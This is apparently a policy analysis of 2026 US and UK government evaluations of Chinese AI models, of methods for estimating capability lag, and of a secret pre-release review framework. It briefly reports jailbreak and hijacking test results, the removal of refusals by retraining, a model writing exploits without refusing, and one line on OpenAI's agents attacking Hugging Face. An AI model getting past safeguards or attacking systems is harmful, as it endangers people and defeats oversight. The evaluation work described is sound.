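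The jailbreaking result is harder to dismiss. OpenAI and Anthropic can add filters on their own servers, which could give GPT-5 and Opus 4 an advantage over a downloaded model. But gpt-oss has no such protection when someone else runs it, and it also refused most of the requests. DeepSeek had apparently put less effort into training its models to refuse, as Hartford suggests. He says that gpt-oss is also very easy to jailbreak. CAISI's figure comes from a single well-known technique, and another might well have defeated gpt-oss. A determined attacker can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals. When NIST (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, a later Chinese model, it acknowledged that people who run any open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. The difference CAISI measured therefore matters most for casual misuse.

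His objection to the political test is the most convincing. CAISI tested whether models repeated the Chinese government's claims and had no matching questions about the American government's. The American models took the test too, but it was not designed to detect an American bias. The test can support the finding that DeepSeek's models favour Beijing's account of events, but it can't show that American models are politically neutral, and CAISI didn't claim that it did.

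A more balanced design was available in CSIS's *Hawkish AI?*, which added DeepSeek to an existing benchmark on foreign policy decisions. The benchmark gives models from different developers the same scenarios and tests for bias in any direction. CAISI's defenders could reply that its mandate was to find malign foreign influence, and that a Chinese law requiring censorship gives it something specific to look for. Those reasons justify including the test, but they also confirm that the mandate shaped the choice of questions.

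Hartford's remaining complaint was that outsiders couldn't reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks. Private tests protect against contamination, but readers have to trust the tester, and Lutnick's language made that harder. But the main capability finding doesn't depend on the private tests. Anyone can run Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, and the best American model was clearly ahead on both.

### The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking

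The next Chinese model CAISI evaluated was Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The evaluation was much shorter and came out on December 12 without a statement from Lutnick. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, well above V3.1, but the two tied at 40% on Cybench. It solved 56.2% of SWE-bench Verified, 10 points behind Opus 4. It did better in mathematics, scoring 93.1% on SMT 2025, slightly ahead of GPT-5. It also beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks, and CAISI said it had advanced the open-weight frontier. CAISI saw the release as a sign of growing depth in China's AI industry, because several companies could now build models at this level. That partly answered the complaint that DeepSeek alone had represented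 China.

CAISI also extended the political test to Spanish and Arabic. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, roughly as many as R1-0528's. Its answers agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Censorship can therefore depend heavily on the language of the question, and a test in English alone would have missed most of it. These percentages aren't comparable with those from September because CAISI had enlarged its set of questions. CAISI still had no equivalent test for American narratives.

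Despite its ability, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads a month after release as R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. So gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1, the model that had caused such alarm.

Neither evaluation estimated how many months the difference in scores represented. A member of Congress could learn from them that GPT-5 was 33 points ahead of DeepSeek on a hacking benchmark, but not whether the American lead was closer to three months or 18 months.

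## Measuring China's lag in months: the 2026 assessments

CAISI estimated the American lead on May 1, 2026. It concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model it had tested in April, was about eight months behind the frontier. This capability lag is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a rival's model that matches it.

A lag in months is easier to understand and to quote in a hearing than a page of benchmark scores, but it is two steps removed from the test results. CAISI first combined each model's results into a single score and then converted the scores into dates.

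### From test results to a score

Benchmark scores are difficult to combine because some benchmarks are much harder than others and not every model is tested on all of them. CAISI borrowed from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. If many students answer overlapping sets of questions, a statistician can jointly estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty. CAISI treated AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

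It used the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model. Each AI model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the AI model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

An AI model whose capability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. CAISI fitted θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain.

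CAISI reported capability on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro's odds are about 1 to 14, which is a 7% chance of success. On an easy task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 Pro would still succeed about 88% of the time.

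A benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, which hides some of this difference. Suppose both models always solve the easier half of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 solves each harder task half the time. The formula makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a harder task 14 times V4 Pro's, yet GPT-5.5 would score 75% overall and V4 Pro about 53%.

The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every subject. CAISI chose this version because it was simple and predicted results well. But if a model is strong in mathematics and weak in hacking, a single score understates the first ability and overstates the second.

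### From a score to a date

The simplest way to estimate a Chinese model's lag is to find an older American model with a similar score and compare their release dates. V4 Pro scored similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

CAISI also plotted scores against release dates, drew a trend line for each country, and measured the lag as the horizontal distance between the two lines. In May, this method also gave a lag of roughly eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the rules it used that July. A model counts as frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model from the same country. CAISI fitted a straight line through each country's frontier models, starting from the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support step-by-step reasoning.

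If GPT-5 was near 800 points, the American frontier had risen by about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. V4 Pro's score had a margin of error of 28 points either way, equal to about half a month of progress at that rate. But that margin doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the different benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report.

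### Where the gap came from

CAISI's results table has nine benchmarks. These are the percentages for V4 Pro and two American models, with V4 Pro's distance from GPT-5.5 in the last column:

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 44 | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 | 33 |
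| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 74 | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 90 | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 | 0 |

V4 Pro was more than 30 points behind on three benchmarks and no more than 7 behind on the other six, with a near tie in mathematics. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks but finished 199 points below it overall.

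The size of GPT-5.5's lead depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. A plain average of the percentages shows this, though it is cruder than CAISI's method. If all nine benchmarks count equally, GPT-5.5 leads by about 14 percentage points. If the five domains count equally, it leads by 20, because CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each make up a whole domain while the three mathematics tests share one. CAISI had a sensible reason to weight by domain, since a subject could otherwise dominate simply by having more tests, but this made one set of abstract puzzles count as much as all the mathematics tests combined.

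The widest gap is also one of the less certain, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks and used the item response method to estimate its score on the whole set.

### The argument over private tests

V4 Pro did badly on both PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI kept PortBench private. The ARC Prize Foundation, which built ARC-AGI-2, does not publish the set of puzzles CAISI used, though a few outside parties may have seen them.

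The argument for held-out tests is that models may have trained on public test questions and that developers can choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's two-month figure is one example. Another comes from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which placed its GLM-5.2 model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. But GLM-5.2 scored about 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% of the older Opus 4.6.

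The objection to these assessments is the one Hartford made to the 2025 report, that outsiders cannot check the results. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* offered the deliberately uncharitable summary that American models "do best on benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter preferred the kinder explanation that DeepSeek had tuned V4 Pro for public tests, but pointed out that honest evaluators can still bias a comparison if they miss more of the bugs that affect some models than others.

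To guard against such errors, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's published score on GPQA-Diamond. This is good evidence that the model was running properly, but weaker evidence for PortBench, where the model has to use software tools over many steps and more can go wrong.

The complaint applies fully only to PortBench. V4 Pro was furthest behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as a public benchmark. Without PortBench, two large gaps remain, one of them on a test that a private foundation controls. Contamination can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.5's lead was also large on a public test. V4 Pro may be weaker at hacking and unfamiliar puzzles than at science and mathematics exam questions.

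CAISI says it fixed its benchmarks in advance, which outsiders could verify if it published the list before testing. The commitment covers only one assessment, and CAISI changed the set of benchmarks before the next one.

### Is V4 Pro cheap?

In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek more expensive than a comparable American model. This time it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper on most benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

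To choose an American model for a fair comparison with V4 Pro, CAISI excluded those that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained, with an overall score of 749. CAISI then compared the cost of running the two models on tasks that both solved. This prevents a model from appearing cheaper because it stopped early, but it leaves out money spent on failed attempts. CAISI also omitted PortBench, because its cost method could not handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2, because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run.

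The price lists help to explain why the answer varied:

| Price per million tokens | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated (cached) input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Either V4 Pro or GPT-5.4 mini can be cheaper, depending on the job, even when both use the same number of tokens. A long job that involves reading one million new tokens, rereading ten million and writing one million costs about $5.37 with V4 Pro and $6.00 with GPT-5.4 mini. If the job instead involves reading one million new tokens once and writing 100,000, V4 Pro costs $2.09 and GPT-5.4 mini $1.20.

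The Chinese models look far cheaper in other comparisons. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026) puts the cost per cyber task at $0.28 for V4 Pro and $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, about 45 times as much. The American think tank CNAS put the difference on OpenRouter at up to 17 times, according to a Chinese translation of its report in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

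The British and American governments reached such different answers mainly because they chose different American models. AISI picked a flagship that was about as good at hacking as V4 Pro, whereas CAISI looked for the cheapest adequate substitute. CAISI's comparison is more useful to a company deciding what to buy. AISI's is more useful for judging misuse, because it shows how cheaply an attacker can get an ability that was at the frontier five months earlier, in a model without the developer's controls.

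### GLM-5.2 and a shorter lag

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI published its assessment a month later. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Overall, its capability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber tasks, it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro did about equally well on most tests, so the fall in China's estimated lag from eight months to six does not necessarily mean that China was catching up. Their scores were within about 2 percentage points of each other on all seven non-cyber benchmarks that both took. GLM-5.2's clearest advantage was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where it scored 39% against V4 Pro's estimated 32%.

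CAISI had also changed the tests. The July results have no abstract reasoning domain, so they leave out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had been 33 points behind. They add ExploitBench, whose tasks all involve known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. On that test, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%. The shorter overall lag probably reflects both better hacking and a different set of tests, but the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

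Small set-up decisions also affected scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI gave the models a prompt from Zhipu that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Without it, scores were 5% to 10% lower. The best and worst mathematics scores in the July table differ by less than that, so using a plain prompt for only one country's models could have created a false gap.

CAISI tested the American models with their developers' external safeguards switched off. The American cyber scores therefore come from systems that ordinary customers cannot use, while anyone can download GLM-5.2.

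The same assessment also tested for hazards, with mixed results. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a large improvement on the DeepSeek models of 2025. It refused most of the openly malicious questions about hacking, but when CAISI asked it to build working exploits without overtly malicious framing, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

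### Britain's measure of the cyber gap

AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. It didn't compare countries, but both open-weight models in its published results were Chinese.

On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when new.

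UK AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it had made no special effort to find their best settings.

AISI's result for GLM-5.2 on short tasks agrees with CAISI's cyber result. This agreement gives some support to CAISI's methods, but the two bodies work together closely, so their results are not fully independent.

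### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was one of the largest open-weight models ever announced. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Washington that China was rapidly erasing the American lead.

A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published much less dramatic joint results, though these covered only cyber tasks. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2. But in 41 tasks it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most cyber-capable models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

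On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its average is close to the 16 steps AISI had found for Opus 4.6, which would put Kimi K3 about five months behind on this one network.

The joint assessment gave no overall estimate of the lag. CAISI placed Kimi K3 on its chart of cyber capability, but with an unusually wide margin of error because it had only the ExploitBench results. The way Moonshot hosted the model had also limited which tests could be run. Moonshot has since released the weights, as TechInformed reported, so anyone with enough hardware can now test the model more thoroughly.

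Working quickly limited how much CAISI could assess. It took a month to publish a broad assessment of GLM-5.2, and in a week it could produce only a narrow one of Kimi K3. CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major release. That might be long enough to warn of a specific danger, but would probably be too short for a useful estimate of a lag. Scores also vary a little when tests are repeated. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one.

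Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. GLM-5.3 was an early test of whether open-weight models would reproduce the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, which AISI had warned in July it couldn't predict from its estimate.

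The official results suggest a large improvement. In September CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. On October 30 Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The House committees, however, had to rely on Anthropic for a comparison with Mythos Preview.

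Zhipu's own figures are hard to compare with the government's. According to the notes in *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model's page on Hugging Face, the company pooled results from three "revisions" of each ExploitBench task and counted everything the model achieved in any of them. It also ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whereas CAISI had used its own version of the test for GLM-5.2. Pooling can only raise a score, so a higher number from Zhipu wouldn't by itself show that CAISI had underrated its models.

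Beyond hacking, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* reported that the model scored 60 on the testing company's general index, against a median of 35, and ranked eighth of 181. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a commentary on the release, found it puzzling that American companies had far more resources and still couldn't get further ahead.

### Independent estimates

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index on which GPT-5 scores 150. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

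These estimates are less exact than they look. Epoch AI gave DeepSeek V3.2, a model from December 2025, a score of 144.6, with a plausible range from about 141 to 147. Epoch AI has found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, the range for V3.2 equals about five months of progress at the frontier.

Converting points into months can also give conflicting answers. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 were four months behind closed ones on average, with a gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take about seven months to gain 8 points. Both figures can be right because scores rise in jumps. Suppose the leading model scores 150 in January, an American company releases one that scores 158 in April, and a Chinese model reaches 150 in May. The Chinese model matches the best model of four months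 earlier but is 8 points behind the current leader.

| Estimate | Model tested | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General index | 7 on average |
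| CNAS, 2026 | Chinese models | General | 3 to 12 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, seems to contradict all of these. According to the survey, the gap between the best American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely". Caixin Global (2026) reported the survey's figure as 2.7%, about two weeks before CAISI announced its estimate of an eight-month lag. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

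A percentage gap means little unless the scale has a natural zero. V4 Pro's score of 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260. But CAISI's formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 20% without changing any predictions. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek V3.2 was only 5% below GPT-5.2, released the same month. A gap of 2.7% is therefore compatible with a lag of several months.

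The AI Index also acknowledges growing doubts about how reliable benchmarks are. A gap appears to close on saturated tests even if it is still wide on harder problems.

### Using the figure

A lag estimate is most useful for planning defences. UK AISI calls the lag preparation time, the period in which defenders with access to the best closed models may act before similar abilities become available without the same controls. The average lag is the wrong number to plan around, because an agency that allows seven months to fix its software will be too late if the next open-weight model arrives after four, as has happened before.

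A writer called scaling01 argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* that the lag matters because it affects who controls the future. Months are a poor unit for that question because they don't show how much better the leading model is. AISI's estimates of the length of cyber tasks that models can complete rose much faster in 2026 than in 2025. If that length doubles every eight months, a model eight months behind can do tasks half as long as the leader's. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a model with the same eight-month lag can do tasks less than a third as long.

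The figure also doesn't show why China is behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) linked a possible lag of up to nine months to export controls and action against distillation, which is training a model on the output of a stronger one. A rise to nine months wouldn't by itself show that the controls worked, because CAISI had already estimated V4 Pro's lag at eight months, and its choice of tests can change the estimate by more than one month.

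Governments can change the measured lag without affecting what anyone can build, because the lag depends on release dates. If a safety review delayed every American release by a month, Chinese models would appear a month closer.

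## Testing American models before release: the 2026 order and its secret results

CAISI tested Chinese models after their release. Testing an American model before release requires the developer's consent and may delay the launch. In May 2026 President Trump called off a plan for such tests because he feared it would make the United States lose its lead over China, but he signed a similar plan twelve days later.

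### The alarm over Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to a limited group of companies and organisations, to look for security flaws. That month, AISI found that the model could take over a small, weakly defended network by itself. A model that finds many software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders have more to do. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while the software's maintainers have to check every report, write a fix and get users to install it.

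On May 13 members of the House of Representatives wrote about this problem to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose White House office coordinates federal cyber policy. The Office of Representative Latta's *AI Discovered Vulnerability Coordination Letter* (2026) warned that AI systems could find and exploit flaws at a scale existing processes weren't equipped to handle. It asked for a plan to deal with large numbers of reported flaws, and for trusted defenders to get wider but controlled access to the models. The president's order included both ideas three weeks later.

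On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the 2026 order resemble those in the one he revoked. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who gained unusual influence over AI policy after Mythos, seems to have been the main advocate of this reversal.

### A signing called off

On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and everyone else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

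An unnamed official blamed David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry feared a voluntary review could in effect become a licensing requirement, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Another source said Trump hated regulation. Rivalry with China may therefore have been the president's real reason or just the easiest one to give in public.

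The argument about China depends on whether its account of delay is right. A company that takes part in a review will probably release its model later than one that doesn't. But it can keep training its next model while officials test the finished one, so at first it loses sales more than research time. The lost sales eventually matter too, because revenue from sales funds research.

If a review had delayed every American release by 90 days, DeepSeek V4 Pro's measured lag would have shrunk from about eight months to five. Customers would have noticed the difference, but American laboratories would still have had the stronger models.

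Trump's own supporters were also pressing him to do more. Days earlier, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to make testing of advanced models compulsory.

The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that a review had drawbacks but thought it worthwhile. They argued that without an agreed process, officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. They also expected a government with no plan to overreact when an AI-driven attack came.

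### What changed in the order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order is nearly identical to an earlier, cancelled draft, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The main reported change was a shorter review.

| Provision | Draft leaked in May | Order signed on June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for review | 90 days before release | Up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to trusted partners |
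| Threshold for review | Set through a classified benchmark led by the National Security Agency (NSA) | The same |
| Commerce Department's role | Assigned to the secretary | Assigned to the secretary, acting through the director of NIST |
| Compulsory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised |

The cut to 30 days may be smaller than it looks, because the period in the signed order ends when a developer gives its model to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does. If they had it for two months, the public would still wait 90 days.

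The shorter period reduces the number of models officials must review at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If models arrived evenly at that rate, officials would have six under review at any time with 90-day reviews, and two with 30-day reviews. But they would have a third of the time to examine each one, and AISI's experience suggests that good cyber tests take a lot of preparation.

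Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes the order's new wording about NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The wording guaranteed NIST a modest role, since officials only had to consult it. The order put the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security in charge.

### How the review works

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this procedure:

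1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software.
2. The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult the National Cyber Director and other officials first.
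3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. Officials have to protect the company's secrets and the security of the model.
5. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their own defences.

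Steps 3 to 5 are voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that companies couldn't opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the order instructs the agency to run the benchmark whether or not they cooperate. This is true only of models that the NSA can access as a customer or download.

The order also says that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or permit for AI models. But the clause doesn't take away powers that officials have under other laws, such as export controls.

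The benchmark covers only cyber skills, so it leaves out biological weapons, one of the dangers CAISI is mandated to test for. It could show that OpenAI's agents were capable of their July attack on Hugging Face, but not that they were likely to attempt it unprompted.

Because the threshold is classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will meet it. The law firm Ropes & Gray raised this problem in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). It added that foreign developers might hesitate to hand their models to an American intelligence agency, and that their own governments might object.

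The choice of the NSA also mixes two motives. The agency wants to protect American networks, so it needs to know which models can attack them. It also spies on other countries and might want to use those models itself. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on making the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists keeping the United States the global leader in AI among the order's aims, alongside better cybersecurity.

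### Restrictions before the rules were ready

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They restricted a model after ten.

In the second week of June, Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with additional safeguards. The Commerce Department then issued its June 12 order on foreign nationals' access. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over the government's secrecy, states that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline worldwide. The company presumably could not check every user's nationality in that time. The department relied on an export-control power that, according to the complaint, it had never used to control access to an AI model.

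A Wall Street Journal reporter said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that officials feared users could get past Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. The department let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again before it lifted all the controls on June 30. It didn't publicly name the partners or explain how it chose them.

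Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. So the administration was already selecting trusted partners before there was a framework for doing so.

Both sides of the May argument could cite these events as support. Sacks had warned that voluntary reviews would become compulsory, and within weeks the government was deciding who could use two companies' models. But the order's review process didn't exist yet, so it can't have caused the restrictions. They look more like the improvised reaction that Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted would happen if the government had no settled procedure.

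### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework had been completed by the deadline, but wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Many people had expected to read the framework because the order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold. The official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

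Some of the contents leaked the next day. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cited sources who said that a covered model must be closed-source, state of the art and a national security risk, though the framework doesn't clearly define the last two terms. The government would keep models in high-security storage, log everyone who used them and limit which employees had access. Officials from several offices would share the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to the public but leaves less time to fix a serious fault.

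The framework excludes open models. On safety grounds alone, these have the stronger case for review, because a company can restrict or withdraw a closed model after release, as Anthropic did in June, but not an open-weight one. The exemption makes more sense as a response to China. American officials were worried that American companies were starting to rely on Chinese open-weight models, and a review could have discouraged American developers from offering alternatives. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and an advocate of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick in Washington the week before. It isn't known whether he influenced the exemption.

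The government hasn't published a list of participants. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and officials presented the final version to companies at the White House on August 4. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present and reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft.

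In late June the White House was still pressing Meta to sign an agreement, while OpenAI and Google were already submitting models, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

Developers can agree to a procedure without submitting a model, and the public can't tell which models have been reviewed under the framework. The clearest sign that officials were testing new models was the September dispute with Britain over who should test them first.

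Smaller companies complained that they couldn't decide whether to join a scheme they hadn't seen. *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reported a wider worry that firms outside the briefing wouldn't volunteer because they knew too little about it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's policy.

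Secrecy can also help the largest companies. A developer that has read the rules can prepare its model and paperwork for them, and its customers may trust a model more if they know the government has looked at it. Officials left most open-source developers out of the preview. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from left and right asked in September for the rules to be published.

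Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the documents on August 7 and sued on September 1. It asked for the text of the framework, its legal authority, the participants' names and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not for the classified benchmark or threshold. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

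### The order to stop publishing

The benchmark and the framework were new, but CAISI had been publishing model assessments since 2025. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. CAISI would continue testing models and sharing results inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the account, which relied on unnamed sources.

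The Journal's sources also described a dispute over responsibilities, as some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before, and it later asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may be sincere about safety, but it may also prefer dealing with one familiar civilian office to dealing with several unfamiliar security agencies.

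On June 30 Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In the letter, which appears in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he supported the NSA's role and the need to protect American technology. He argued that published research also helps American companies and independent testers improve. His main example was CAISI's work on DeepSeek, from which businesses had learned about the security flaws in a Chinese product.

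Budd used rivalry as an argument for openness. An administration that wants customers to choose American AI has a reason to publish the faults of Chinese models, but not those of American ones.

### What CAISI went on publishing

Congress began asking in August why CAISI no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to ABC News. Yet the assessments of Chinese models continued:

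| Date in 2026 | Model assessed | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| May 1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI |
| June | Officials reportedly tell CAISI to stop | |
| July | GLM-5.2 | CAISI |
| July | Kimi K3 | CAISI and UK AISI |
| September 17 | GLM-5.3 | CAISI |

The halt was therefore incomplete. It may have applied only to certain reports, or officials may have approved exceptions. CAISI may instead have resumed part of its work after a short pause, since its assessment of GLM-5.2 came out about two weeks after Budd's letter. The letter could have helped, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

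It is harder to show that only the reports on American models stopped, because CAISI had published so few of them. It released joint reports with Britain on two American models in late 2024. Its best-known reports since then, on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking, included American models only for comparison. CAISI never published most of the evaluations it had completed by May 2026. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency.

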